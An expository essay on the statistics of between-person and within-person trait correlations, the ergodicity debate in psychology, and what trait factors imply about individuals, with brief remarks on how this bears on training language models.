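# Trait correlations across people and trait organisation within one person: the ergodicity problem and its bearing on language models

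## What a correlation across people describes

Personality psychology describes people by their traits, which are lasting tendencies to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Across a population, people who score high on one trait tend to score high on certain others, as with honesty and kindness. This correlation describes how people differ from one another. It doesn't establish that whatever links honesty and kindness across the population also links them within each person, so it leaves open whether someone who became less honest would also become less kind. It also leaves open whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, would become less kind if its developers trained it to be less honest. Using the correlation to draw a conclusion about one person takes several further steps, and some of them fail.

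### Traits, states and factors

A trait score is usually an average of a person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour over many occasions, or the result of a questionnaire in which people describe how they generally are. A state is the same kind of thought, feeling or behaviour at one moment. Someone with a high trait score for honesty can still lie on a particular occasion.

Psychologists arrived at most of the familiar traits through factor analysis. They ask many people to rate themselves or others on a long list of adjectives and compute the correlation between every pair of adjectives across those people. Then they look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for these correlations. Each adjective has a loading on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two. If there is only one factor, the model implies that the correlation between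 two adjectives is the product of their loadings, so adjectives with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42.

Five factors turn up most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists call them the Big Five, but the number is open to dispute. *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* cites reviews across languages that favour six. Those six are the basis of a rival model, HEXACO, whose extra factor is honesty–humility.

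How honesty is classified therefore depends on the model. *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?* explains that one standard Big Five inventory counts straightforwardness as a facet of agreeableness, alongside altruism and tender-mindedness, so honesty and kindness share a factor. HEXACO scores honesty separately, and its link with kindness then looks modest. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports correlations between honesty–humility and compassion of 0.24 in one study and 0.27 in another. The correlations with politeness were about twice as high, at 0.51 and 0.48. A correlation of about 0.25, as with compassion, leaves many honest people who are not especially kind. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the more honest half of the population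 are also in the more compassionate half, compared with 50 by chance.

### Cattell's data box

In 1952 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed treating all psychological data as a sample from a box with three dimensions: people, variables and occasions. Once the variables are fixed, say as honesty and kindness, the box reduces to a sheet with people along one side and occasions along the other. Different kinds of study take different slices of this sheet, as Hamaker (2024) explains in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*.

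| Kind of study | People | Occasions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional survey | Many | One | How people differ on that occasion |
| Time series | One | Many | How one person fluctuates |
| Panel study | Many | A few | How people differ, and whether their order holds over time |
| Experience sampling | Many | Many, several a day for days or weeks | How people differ on average and how each one fluctuates |

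Factor analysis needs only a table of correlations, so it can be run on any of these slices. Cattell proposed factoring a single person's time series to find that person's factor structure, a method he called P-technique. The factors summarise whichever slice was analysed, and the Big Five came from the slice that covers many people.

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, go further and argue that the slices contain different variables, although researchers give them the same names. "Kindness" in a survey compares a woman with other people, while "kindness" in her diary compares her with herself on other days. Their standard example of a pattern that exists only across people is Charles Spearman's famous finding that scores on different intelligence tests all correlate positively. No amount of data from one person could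 show this pattern, because it consists of comparisons with others.

A single score shows the difference. Suppose the woman rates her kindness today at 6 on a seven-point scale, her long-run average is 6.5, and the population's average is 5. Today's score is half a point below her own average and one point above the population's. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, split that one-point difference into two parts: her average is 1.5 points above the population's, and today's score is 0.5 points below her average.

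### Three correlations and how they combine

The same split works for every person and every occasion. Schuurman (2025), in *Types of variation*, writes the score of person $i$ on occasion $t$ as

$$y_{it} = b_i + w_{it}$$

where $b_i$ is the person's long-run average and $w_{it}$ the momentary deviation from it. With two variables, three different correlations follow:

- The between-person correlation relates people's averages. It is positive if people who are more honest on the whole are also kinder on the whole.
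- The within-person correlation relates one person's deviations across occasions. It is positive if she is kinder than usual at the moments when she is more honest than usual.
- The cross-sectional correlation relates the raw scores of many people on one occasion, and so mixes the other two.

Hamaker and Hoekstra illustrate the mixing with a hypothetical study of coffee and nervousness. In a daily diary, every participant is more nervous on days when they drink more coffee, yet a survey of many people finds no relation between the two. Both results can hold if habitual coffee drinkers are calmer on average, because the negative between-person correlation then cancels the positive within-person one.

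How much each part counts depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a variable's total variance that lies between people's averages. If the variance of people's averages is 3 and the typical person's own variance over time is 1, the total is 4 and the ICC is 0.75. Random errors in answering count as momentary deviation, so a noisier measure has a lower ICC. In the ICC, "between-person variance" means the variance of people's averages, but Schuurman warns that some researchers use the term for the variance of anything that differs from person to person, including scores from a single occasion.

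The formula that joins the three correlations takes a few lines to derive. Standardise both variables, $x$ and $y$, so that each has a total variance of 1. The ICC is then the variance of the averages, and 1 minus the ICC is the variance of the deviations. The covariance of $b_x + w_x$ with $b_y + w_y$ has four pieces. Two of them pair people's averages on one variable with momentary deviations on the other, and these vanish if the deviations are unrelated to the averages. What is left is

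$$r = \sqrt{ICC_x\,ICC_y}\;r_B + \sqrt{(1-ICC_x)(1-ICC_y)}\;r_W$$

with $r$ the cross-sectional, $r_B$ the between-person and $r_W$ the within-person correlation. The result is an old one. Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models*, credit it to Robinson and to Dansereau and colleagues among others, and Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, works out its stranger consequences.

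The assumption about deviations is mild over the long run, because each person's deviations from their own average sum to zero, but it can fail on a particular day. If a researcher hands out questionnaires in exam week, and exams raise anxiety most in people who are already anxious, that week's deviations are correlated with the averages, and the two dropped pieces have to be included again.

If the between-person correlation is 0.6 and the within-person correlation is −0.2, people who are more honest in general are also kinder in general, but each person is slightly less kind than usual when more honest than usual. With both ICCs at 0.5, the cross-sectional correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.2. With both at 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.44, and with both at 0.2, it is −0.04. The two underlying correlations are the same in all three cases, and only the balance between stable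 differences and momentary fluctuation changes. A survey researcher who saw 0.2 or 0.44 could not tell from it that the relation within each person is negative.

Trait questionnaires probably belong near the high end of that range. Someone asked how they generally behave gives a rough average, even if they answer only once, whereas someone asked about the past hour does not. So the figure of about 0.25 for honesty–humility and compassion is likely to be close to a between-person correlation, and it shows almost nothing about the within-person one. With both ICCs at 0.8, raising the within-person correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the cross-sectional correlation by only 0.2.

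The two weights in the formula add up to 1 only when the ICCs are equal. When the ICCs differ, the cross-sectional correlation is not an average of the other two correlations and can fall outside their range. In one of Hamaker's examples, the ICCs are 0.1 and 0.9, which makes both weights 0.3. A between-person correlation of 0.5 and a within-person correlation of 0.32 then give a cross-sectional correlation of 0.246, lower than either.

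Within-person correlations also differ from person to person, and the formula uses a pooled correlation that need not equal their average. Hamaker gives the example of a population in which the two variables have a covariance of 1 for everyone, but each variable has a variance of 1.25 for half the people and 5 for the other half. Each person's correlation is therefore 0.8 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, for an average of 0.5. The pooled correlation is 0.32 because people who fluctuate more count more heavily in it, and nobody in the population has that correlation. The pooled and average correlations have to agree only under special conditions, such as ergodicity (the same statistics across people at one time as across time in one person).

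The between-person correlation cannot be observed directly either. Researchers have to estimate each person's average from a limited number of occasions, so some momentary deviation remains in the estimate. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* derives the result in its title from this. In the example with both ICCs at 0.5, the correlation between observed averages would be about 0.47 with five independent occasions per person and 0.58 with fifty, compared with a true value of 0.6.

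### Three questions about one individual

Talk of traits "going together" in a person can mean at least three things.

Saying that two traits go together in a person can mean that they fluctuate together from moment to moment. Measuring this within-person correlation takes many observations of that person. The correlation across people is no substitute, and can even have the opposite sign. For example, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying.

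It can also mean that they change together over years. The averages themselves then shift, whereas the formula above holds them fixed. Someone might grow steadily more honest and kinder between twenty and forty while the two traits show no relation from one day to the next. The changes over years may well have different causes from the daily ones.

It can also mean that changing one trait would change the other. The question about making a person less honest is causal in this way. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, define the effect of talkativeness on well-being, for example, as how happy a particular person would be at the end of today after a talkative day, minus how happy the same person would be after an untalkative one. Only one of the two days happens, so nobody can observe the effect for one individual on one day.

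A correlation between two traits doesn't show how changing one would affect the other, because different causal arrangements can produce the same correlation. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.25 between honesty and kindness, and a simple linear model holds. The same data could arise because honesty produces kindness, because kindness produces honesty, or because a certain upbringing produces both. In the first case, lowering a person's honesty by one standard deviation would lower their kindness by a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other two, it would not change their kindness.

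Following one person over time removes part of the difficulty. Upbringing does not vary from day to day, so as long as its effects stay constant, it cannot explain why someone's honesty and kindness rise and fall together. Other things that vary over time could still explain it. In Rohrer and Murayama's example, a party makes people both talkative and happy, whether or not talking makes them happier. They also point out that a randomised experiment that measures each person once can establish a causal effect, though only as an average over the people in it. Correlations across people can also be evidence of causation. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that the case against smoking rests largely on systematic comparisons between people. Those comparisons also needed causal assumptions, and they worked by ruling out theories that could not have produced the pattern.

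Dispositions pose a further problem that smoking does not. Nearly all psychological interventions change several variables at once, which Rohrer and Murayama call "fat-handed", a term they borrow. The effect may also depend on the method. An employer could make a clerk less honest by paying her to deceive customers, and a friend could do so by persuading her that white lies spare people's feelings, but the two would probably affect her kindness differently. On one account of causation, "the effect of lower honesty" is therefore not well defined until someone specifies the intervention. On a rival account, which Judea Pearl defends, the effect exists regardless, but estimating it requires knowing how honesty, kindness and related traits cause one another, which psychologists mostly don't know.

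The causal question matters in practice for language models, because training deliberately changes a model and developers need to know what else will change. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, predict that training a model on one behaviour will also produce others, because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". Africa and Irving (2026), at the research group Resolution, attribute such links to the human-written text that models learn from. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, apply human trait data directly. They profiled narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people and used that profile as the standard of comparison for models they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of questionnaire items.

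## The ergodicity argument and the formal replies to it

The formula for the cross-sectional correlation shows how a pattern across people can differ from the patterns within them. In the early 2000s Peter Molenaar, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam with a background in signal analysis, made a more general argument using theorems from physics about when an average over a population equals an average over time. He concluded that psychologists cannot assume that a result about a population also describes its members, unless the population meets conditions that real populations hardly ever meet.

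### From gas molecules to people

The theorems grew out of Ludwig Boltzmann's work on statistical mechanics, which explains the properties of a gas by the motion of its molecules. A physicist can average a quantity such as speed over one molecule followed for a very long time, or over all the molecules at one instant. Boltzmann's ergodic hypothesis was, roughly, that the two averages agree for a pure gas kept at a fixed temperature in an isolated container. Mathematicians including George Birkhoff and John von Neumann later proved theorems that specify when such averages agree.

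*When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits Molenaar with apparently being the first to connect ergodicity with the question of whether group results apply to individuals. Molenaar (2003), in *State Space Techniques in Structural Equation Modeling*, puts people in the place of molecules. If $y_{it}$ is the score of person $i$ on occasion $t$, the average over time for one person and the average over people on one occasion are

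$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(y_{it}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(y_{it})$$

Here $f(y)$ is the quantity the researcher wants to average. If $f(y)=y$, the average is a mean. If $f$ gives squares or products of deviations, the average is a variance or a covariance. The process is ergodic if the two sides are equal.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates ergodicity with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. In an ergodic process, any row has the same mean and standard deviation as any column, apart from chance differences. If 20% of an ergodic population smoked today, everyone in it would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

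Molenaar turned the point into a programme for the discipline in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), "idiographic" meaning concerned with the single case. The argument runs as follows:

1. An analysis of how people differ and an analysis of how one person varies over time are certain to give the same results only if the process is ergodic.
2. A process is ergodic only if it is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and homogeneous (they are the same for everyone).
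3. Psychological processes almost always violate at least one of these conditions, because people develop, learn and differ from one another.
4. So a researcher may not assume that a result about differences between people describes variation within any of them.
5. So psychology has to study individuals by observing each of them over time.

Most of the dispute is about how much steps 4 and 5 claim. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, quote the manifesto's moderate claim that psychometrics is "incomplete" because it lacks a scientific study of the individual. Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, go further, writing that, except on rare occasions, analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual, and that analyses of variation within a person have to replace them.

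### Stationarity and homogeneity

Both conditions have exact definitions. For scores that follow a bell curve, means and covariances settle everything else, so the definitions need only those two. Person $i$'s process is stationary if

$$E[y_{it}]=\mu_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(y_{it},\,y_{i,t+u})=C_i(u)\qquad\text{for every } t$$

The person's mean $\mu_i$ is constant over time, and the covariance $C_i(u)$ between two of their scores depends only on the time $u$ between them. With several variables, $\mu_i$ is a list of means and $C_i(u)$ a table of covariances. A population is homogeneous if $\mu_i$ and $C_i(u)$ are the same for every person. Molenaar adds a technical condition that rules out perfectly regular cycles.

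Learning breaks stationarity, as in Hamaker and Schuurman's example of pupils in a mathematics class whose frustration fades as they master the material. Suppose that over five lessons every pupil's frustration falls from 6 to 2 while the number of problems they solve rises from 2 to 10, with some random variation for each pupil. Within each pupil, the two variables have a strong negative correlation over the five lessons. Across pupils in any single lesson, they are uncorrelated, because all the pupils have progressed equally far and differ only by random variation. Someone who surveyed the class once would therefore miss the correlation present in every pupil, even though the pupils are homogeneous.

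Homogeneity can fail even when everyone is stationary. In another of Hamaker and Schuurman's examples, some children try harder at schoolwork after they have felt in control of it, and others try less hard. If the correlation between feeling in control and effort were 0.5 in half of the children and −0.5 in the other half, and the children were otherwise alike, the correlation across children in a survey would be zero, which doesn't describe any of them.

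A process can be non-ergodic even if everyone reacts in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman also imagine a diary study in which every participant becomes less anxious after a drink, and by the same amount. In a one-evening survey of the same population, however, heavier drinkers are more anxious. The process is non-ergodic only because people differ in their average drinking and average anxiety.

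The variance across people includes the variance of their averages, which no single person's series contains, so the two sides of the ergodic equation can match for everyone only if the intraclass correlation is zero. In an ergodic population, the correlation across people between today's scores and later ones would fall towards zero as the interval grew, and today's kindest people would eventually be no kinder than anyone else. If people have different stable averages, the correlation instead levels off at the intraclass correlation. Evidence of a trait, in the sense of a lasting difference between people, is therefore also evidence that the process is non-ergodic.

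Premise 3 therefore hardly needs testing in trait psychology. The same fact makes the strict definition coarse, because it groups a population whose members differ only in their averages with one whose members have nothing in common.

Molenaar applies the point to classical test theory, the standard account of what a test score means. The theory defines a person's true score as their mean score over many independent repetitions of the test. The process that generates each person's scores is stationary by assumption, but means and variances differ between people, so the population is non-ergodic. Suppose a woman scores exactly 130 every time, the population mean is 100, and the test's reliability across people is 0.80. The usual estimate of her true score pulls it towards the population mean, giving 0.80 × 130 + 0.20 × 100 = 124. This estimate is sensible when nothing else is known about a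 person, but it is wrong for her because her scores contain no error.

### Why factor analysis across people does not detect the differences

Molenaar's simulations suggest that large differences between individuals often won't make a model fitted to the whole group fit badly. He generated data for artificial people who each followed a different factor model, then analysed them together as if they all followed the same one.

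In the simplest version, person $i$'s answers to a set of questionnaire items are

$$y_{ij}=\lambda_{ij}\,\eta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the person's factor score at that moment, $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of item $j$ for that person, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. Standard factor analysis assumes that the loadings are the same for everybody. Here each person draws their own from a bell curve around an average $\lambda_j$. The analysis then takes one set of answers from each person, computes the covariances across people, and fits a one-factor model with common loadings.

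That model fits. Molenaar had proved with a colleague, Kelderman, that if the loadings vary independently of one another, the standard model cannot be told apart from one in which nobody's loadings differ. The reason is visible in the covariance of two items $j$ and $k$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_j,y_k)=\phi\,E[\lambda_{ij}\lambda_{ik}]=\phi\,\lambda_j\lambda_k$$

where $\phi$ is the variance of the factor. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the individual deviations cancel and leave exactly what a single set of loadings would have produced. The deviations do add to the variance of each item separately, but the standard model has a term for that already, namely error. It therefore counts real differences between people as noise. Varying loadings also make extreme scores more common than a bell curve allows, but standard factor analysis uses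 only the covariances.

An example with two items, whose loadings average 0.7 and 0.6, shows how much people's loadings can differ unnoticed. If the factor and both items have a variance of 1, and each loading varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation across people is 0.42, the same as if everyone had the average loadings. Yet about 18 people in 100 have one positive and one negative loading, so the two items move in opposite directions within each of them. The theorem sets no upper limit on the spread of loadings, so this share could be much larger.

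In some of Molenaar's harsher simulations, even the number of factors differed from person to person, and the individual loadings were correlated with one another instead of independent. A standard model with few factors could still fit acceptably. In the one-factor case, correlated loadings mean that the estimated loadings no longer match the average of the individual ones, but researchers can't see this mismatch in real data because they don't know the individual loadings.

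A clean factor solution across people is thus compatible with a population in which many individuals do not have that structure. The simulations do not show whether real populations are like this, because the differences were built in. Molenaar expects such differences because brains wire themselves through self-organising growth, which produces variation beyond what genes and environment account for. He cites a finding that the left and right sides of one person's brainstem differ in their connections as much as the right sides of two people's do. This is a reason to take heterogeneity seriously, but it is far from showing that the items of a kindness questionnaire load differently in different people.

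### What follows from non-ergodicity

If a process is non-ergodic, at least one statistic differs between the population and its members. We cannot tell from the theorems which statistic differs, or by how much. Perhaps only the variances differ, and the correlation of interest is the same at every level. Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at 0.3 between people and at 0.3 within each person, and both have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The correlation in a cross-sectional survey is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The process is still non-ergodic, because people have different averages. Anyone who took the survey correlation as the within-person correlation would be right, but only by luck, because the survey data alone cannot establish that the between-person and within-person correlations are equal.

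The argument therefore shows that a pattern found across people need not hold within one person, or vice versa. Psychologists do seem to assume that such patterns carry over. *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic* (Speelman, Parker and colleagues, 2024) bases the claim in its title on a year of articles from three major journals. But some critics draw a stronger conclusion. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that, because psychological phenomena are non-ergodic, variation between individuals is "uninformative" about variation within them.

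That does not follow, as the formula for the cross-sectional correlation shows. If two momentary states each have an intraclass correlation of only 0.1 and their cross-sectional correlation is 0.6, the pooled within-person correlation must lie between 0.56 and 0.78, whatever the between-person correlation is. The survey therefore indicates the typical within-person relation fairly well, even though the process is non-ergodic. Trait questionnaires have much higher intraclass correlations, so they provide far less information about this relation. Even in the favourable case, the result is a pooled figure that need not hold for any one person.

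The two levels are logically independent, meaning that neither correlation can be deduced from the other. Hunter, Fisher and Geier, in *Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience*, use simulated examples and analytic results to illustrate the independence of within-person processes from between-person differences. A simulation can combine any between-person correlation of averages with any within-person correlation of deviations. Whether the two are related in actual people is an empirical question, and common causes could well make them similar. Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that a direct statistical inference from one level to the other generally fails, but they argue for an indirect inference through a theory with implications for both.

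### Sufficient but not necessary

Adolf and Fried (2019) wrote *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* in reply to a paper stating that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. They object that ergodicity guarantees far more than most inferences need, and that processes lie on a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic.

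*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* introduces the subject with the example of height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also tends to grow heavier. Both conditions for ergodicity fail here, because children's heights are not stationary and people differ in their average height. Height and weight still tend to rise together both across people and within one child, although the exact correlation may differ between the two.

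Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "generalise". Molenaar uses it to mean that every mean, variance and covariance carries over, which makes ergodicity necessary more or less by definition. But "generalise" can also mean that one particular conclusion carries over, such as the sign of a correlation, and ergodicity is not necessary for that. Adolf and Fried are right about this second meaning, which is the one that matters to a clinician or a teacher.

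Their reply defends partial inferences but does not identify which ones are sound. For example, people had to observe children over time to learn that height and weight rise together as a child grows. According to *Beyond the cross-section*, current tests can detect violations of ergodicity but cannot confirm that it holds, which is one reason researchers have begun to develop indices of how far a dataset departs from it.

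### Equivalence after controls

A more constructive reply is to identify what makes the levels differ and check whether they agree once the analysis accounts for it. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* with a measure of anxiety that combines reported nervousness, trembling and sweating. Trembling is a poor indicator of anxiety in someone with Parkinson's disease, as is sweating on a hot day. If a researcher accounts for the disease and the weather, the remaining structure may be the same across people as within each person.

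Formally, let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of a model for person $i$ over time, and $\theta_t$ those of a model for the population on occasion $t$. Full equivalence requires $\theta_i=\theta_t$ for every person and every occasion. Voelkle and colleagues divide each set into parameters that both models share (marked $c$ for common) and parameters that belong to only one of them (marked $u$ for unique), such as a trend over time or a difference between groups. Conditional equivalence then requires only that

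$$(\theta_{ic}\mid\theta_{iu})=(\theta_{tc}\mid\theta_{tu})$$

so that the shared parameters agree after the analysis has allowed for the others.

To test this, they simulated 100 people on 80 occasions, with one factor and three indicators. For each of the 8,000 pairs of person and occasion, they tested whether the same parameters could describe both that person's whole series and the whole population on that occasion. If the individual and population levels are equivalent, about 99% of the tests should find no difference at a 1% significance level. They then built four kinds of difference into the data, one at a time, and repeated the tests with and without controlling for each.

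| Difference built into the data | No difference found, without control | No difference found, with control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | not needed |
| Each person's state partly carries over to the next occasion | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Half the people have four times the variance of the rest | 62.7% | 98.9% |
| Everyone's level rises steadily | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Everyone's level follows a 30-day cycle | 85.3% | 98.3% |

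A steady rise shared by everyone was enough to hide an otherwise identical structure in nine out of ten comparisons. Non-equivalence can have a simple cause, so a researcher who finds it shouldn't conclude that the levels have nothing in common.

The researchers knew what they had put into the simulation, but researchers lack that knowledge about real data, where controls may help only in part. In diaries of attentiveness, controls raised the share of matches from almost none to about half, and one woman's structure still didn't match the population's on any day. A non-significant result also doesn't prove equality, because the test can miss a small difference.

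Traits pose a deeper limit, which Voelkle and colleagues acknowledge. Their first control on the diaries was to subtract each person's own average, which removes the stable differences that make up a trait. The remaining variation between people is in their momentary states on a given day, and this variation may resemble one person's fluctuations. Conditional equivalence can therefore restore a link between states across people and states within a person, but it cannot turn a between-person correlation of traits into a within-person one, because it controls away the correlation between people's averages. Voelkle and colleagues point out that carrying the logic to its end would be absurd. Every person is genetically unique (or nearly so), so a complete control for genes would "explain" all the variation between people and leave nothing to compare.

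Different timescales add to the difficulty. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* describes the structure across people as the indirect, cumulative outcome of a long developmental history, whereas a person's fluctuations over half a year reflect short-term processes more directly. Controlling for this month's mood or fatigue therefore does not remove the effects of twenty years of schooling. Even if the two structures matched perfectly, different causes can produce the same structure at each level, as Voelkle and colleagues also note.

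### Measurement invariance

Another way to relax ergodicity is to divide the model into a part that describes measurement and a part that describes the person. Measurement invariance is the requirement that a questionnaire work in the same way for everyone it compares. Psychologists usually check it between groups, such as men and women, but nothing in the definition prevents a group from consisting of one person, or of one occasion. Applied to both, it says that

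$$f(y\mid\eta,\ \text{person},\ \text{occasion})=f(y\mid\eta)$$

Given the level $\eta$ of the underlying factor, the distribution of answers $y$ does not depend on who is answering or when. In a factor model, this means the loadings, the intercepts (the expected answers when the factor is at zero) and the error variances are the same for all people at all times. The factors themselves can still differ between people in their averages, in how much they fluctuate, and in how much they carry over from day to day.

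Measurement invariance fails if "I helped a colleague today" reflects kindness in one man but only job duties in another, or if a woman reads the question differently after she becomes a manager. When it holds, a researcher can say that a woman's diary and a population survey measure kindness on the same scale, and can compare her kindness today with a man's. Ergodicity implies measurement invariance but requires much more, so data can be invariant without being ergodic. Invariance is still a demanding condition, and Molenaar's simulated people violate it because their loadings differ from person to person.

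Measurement invariance does not constrain the relation between factors. Even if honesty and kindness were measured identically in everyone, they could correlate at 0.5 in one person and at −0.5 in another. An alternative is to preserve this relation by requiring the factors to correlate in the same way in everyone, while letting the items differ from person to person. But if one woman's kindness factor is based on questions about listening and another's on questions about giving money, similar correlations with honesty are weak evidence that the two factors are the same attribute.

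### Randomised trials and the average person

Doctors routinely apply results from groups to individuals. When a drug outperforms a placebo in a trial, they prescribe it to patients who took no part. Adolf and Fried consider random assignment a powerful way to achieve conditional equivalence, because it balances the two groups, apart from chance, even on unmeasured differences. They say that, assuming stability over time, the effect can then be interpreted as an effect within the average person.

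The licence rests on simple arithmetic. Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s outcome with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens, but

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i(1)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i(0)$$

The average of the individual effects equals the difference between two averages, and a trial can estimate each average from a separate group. Stable differences between people don't bias the estimate because they appear in both averages and cancel.

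However, the average may not describe any individual. An average gain of 1 point could mean that everybody gains 1 point, or that half the people gain 3 and the other half lose 1. Dividing the trial into subgroups narrows the range of effects but still does not show how a single patient will respond. The assumption of stability also matters, because a treatment that works in the first month may do nothing in the sixth.

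A trial's averages also do not show whether two dispositions change together within a person. A workplace programme might lower honesty by 2 points in half the staff and kindness by 2 points in the other half. The trial would find an average drop of 1 point in each disposition, just as it would if the programme had lowered both by 1 point in everyone, even though in the first case nobody became both less honest and less kind. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after the programme and assume something about how each person would have changed without it.

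## Whether a trait factor is a cause in a person or a summary of a population

Any guess about how a workplace programme would change one employee depends on what her trait scores stand for. Extraversion may be something inside each person that produces talkativeness, party-going and similar behaviour, so that changing it would change all of that behaviour together. Or the term may only describe how these behaviours correlate across a population, in which case there is nothing in her to change except the behaviours. Factor analysis yields the same factor from the same correlations in either case, so psychologists and philosophers have had to argue about what the factor means.

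### Extraversion as something inside a person

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, two of the psychologists who did most to establish the Big Five, hold that extraversion exists within the person and "causes party-going in individuals". *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, 2009) quotes this line as an example of taking differences between people as evidence of a structure within each person.

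The claim becomes testable once someone writes the factor model for one woman over time. Her score on behaviour $j$ on occasion $t$ is then

$$y_{jt}=\lambda_j\,\theta_t+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

where $\theta_t$ is her extraversion at that moment, $\lambda_j$ is the loading that researchers found across people, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is independent error. If her extraversion rises by one unit, a behaviour with a loading of 0.7 should rise by 0.7 on average, and one with a loading of 0.6 by 0.6. Over many occasions, the covariance between the two should be 0.7 × 0.6 × $\phi$, where $\phi$ is the variance of her own extraversion over time.

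If her extraversion never changes, $\phi$ is zero and so is the covariance. A perfectly stable trait therefore implies that her talkativeness and her party-going vary independently from week to week, however strongly they correlate across people. A factor analysis of her diary would find no extraversion factor. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden pointed out this consequence in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), and added that repeated Big Five questionnaires from individuals seemed to contradict it. McCrae and Costa's view is consistent with that result if extraversion fluctuates around a stable level. But then each person's diary should show the same factor as the population, with the same loadings, which studies of individual factor structures can check.

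### Extraversion as a summary

On the rival view, a factor is a compact description of the data. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, explain the logic of this view, although they reject it for most psychological measurement. On this view, the factor is the variance that the items share, so it is part of the items and cannot cause what they share, because nothing causes itself. Borsboom (2006) makes a similar point about principal components, which are weighted sums of people's answers. If the Big Five are sums of this kind, they cannot cause the answers from which they are calculated.

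An analogy from Borsboom shows how a summary can be informative without describing a mechanism. Two teams of extraterrestrials study cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission. The other watches traffic and concludes that cars differ in sportiness, reliability and luxuriousness. The findings are connected, since sporty cars may well have more cylinders and fewer seats. But sportiness is not a component of any car, and a mechanic who wanted to make a car sportier would have to decide which parts to replace.

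No survey can distinguish the two views, because both lead to the same equations. An experiment could in principle, because if a factor causes its items, changing the factor should change them. But nobody can observe the factor except through the items. Van Bork and colleagues mention heavy drinking as a possible intervention on intelligence. If drunk people score lower on an intelligence test, the alcohol may have lowered their intelligence or directly impaired their answers.

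Van Bork and colleagues still prefer the causal view when the goal is measurement. Factor analysis keeps what the items share and sets aside what is unique to each, which makes sense if the shared part comes from the attribute of interest. Without a common cause, it is hard to see why the unique parts should count for less. This gives psychologists a good reason to state the causal hypothesis openly, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. The debate is still heated. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains that a prominent personality psychologist had compared such unobserved variables to the Easter bunny, and accuses the profession of "latent variable phobia".

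### What a factor model implies about one person

Borsboom and colleagues took a position between these views. They are realists about factors because they think a psychologist who estimates John's extraversion must assume it has a true value, which the estimate could get wrong. But a factor can be real and still be a property only of the population, not of John or anyone else in it, just as income inequality is a real feature of a country but not of any individual citizen.

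A probability in the model can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose John's intelligence is two standard deviations below the mean, and the model gives people at that level a 0.70 probability of solving an easy sum. This could mean that John would solve it on 70% of fresh attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always solve it and the other 30% never do. Test results from many people fit both interpretations equally well. The assumption that the same model holds within each person is called local homogeneity, and it does not follow from the rest of the model. No one can test it directly for a single question, because John would have to forget each attempt before the next.

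The same division applies to causes. Differences in intelligence between groups of people can cause differences in their average test scores, since the two vary together and the scores would be equal if intelligence were equal. Applying this to an individual would mean claiming that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. Borsboom and colleagues object that a standard factor model assigns each person a constant, which cannot be a cause because it does not vary with anything.

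Borsboom and colleagues argue that the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only appears to be about him. For example, saying that he would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly describes a difference between humans and fruit flies, and explains nothing about how his mind worked. Height, by contrast, means the same thing within one person as it does between people, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach a high shelf just as a taller man could. Nobody has shown this for intelligence or extraversion.

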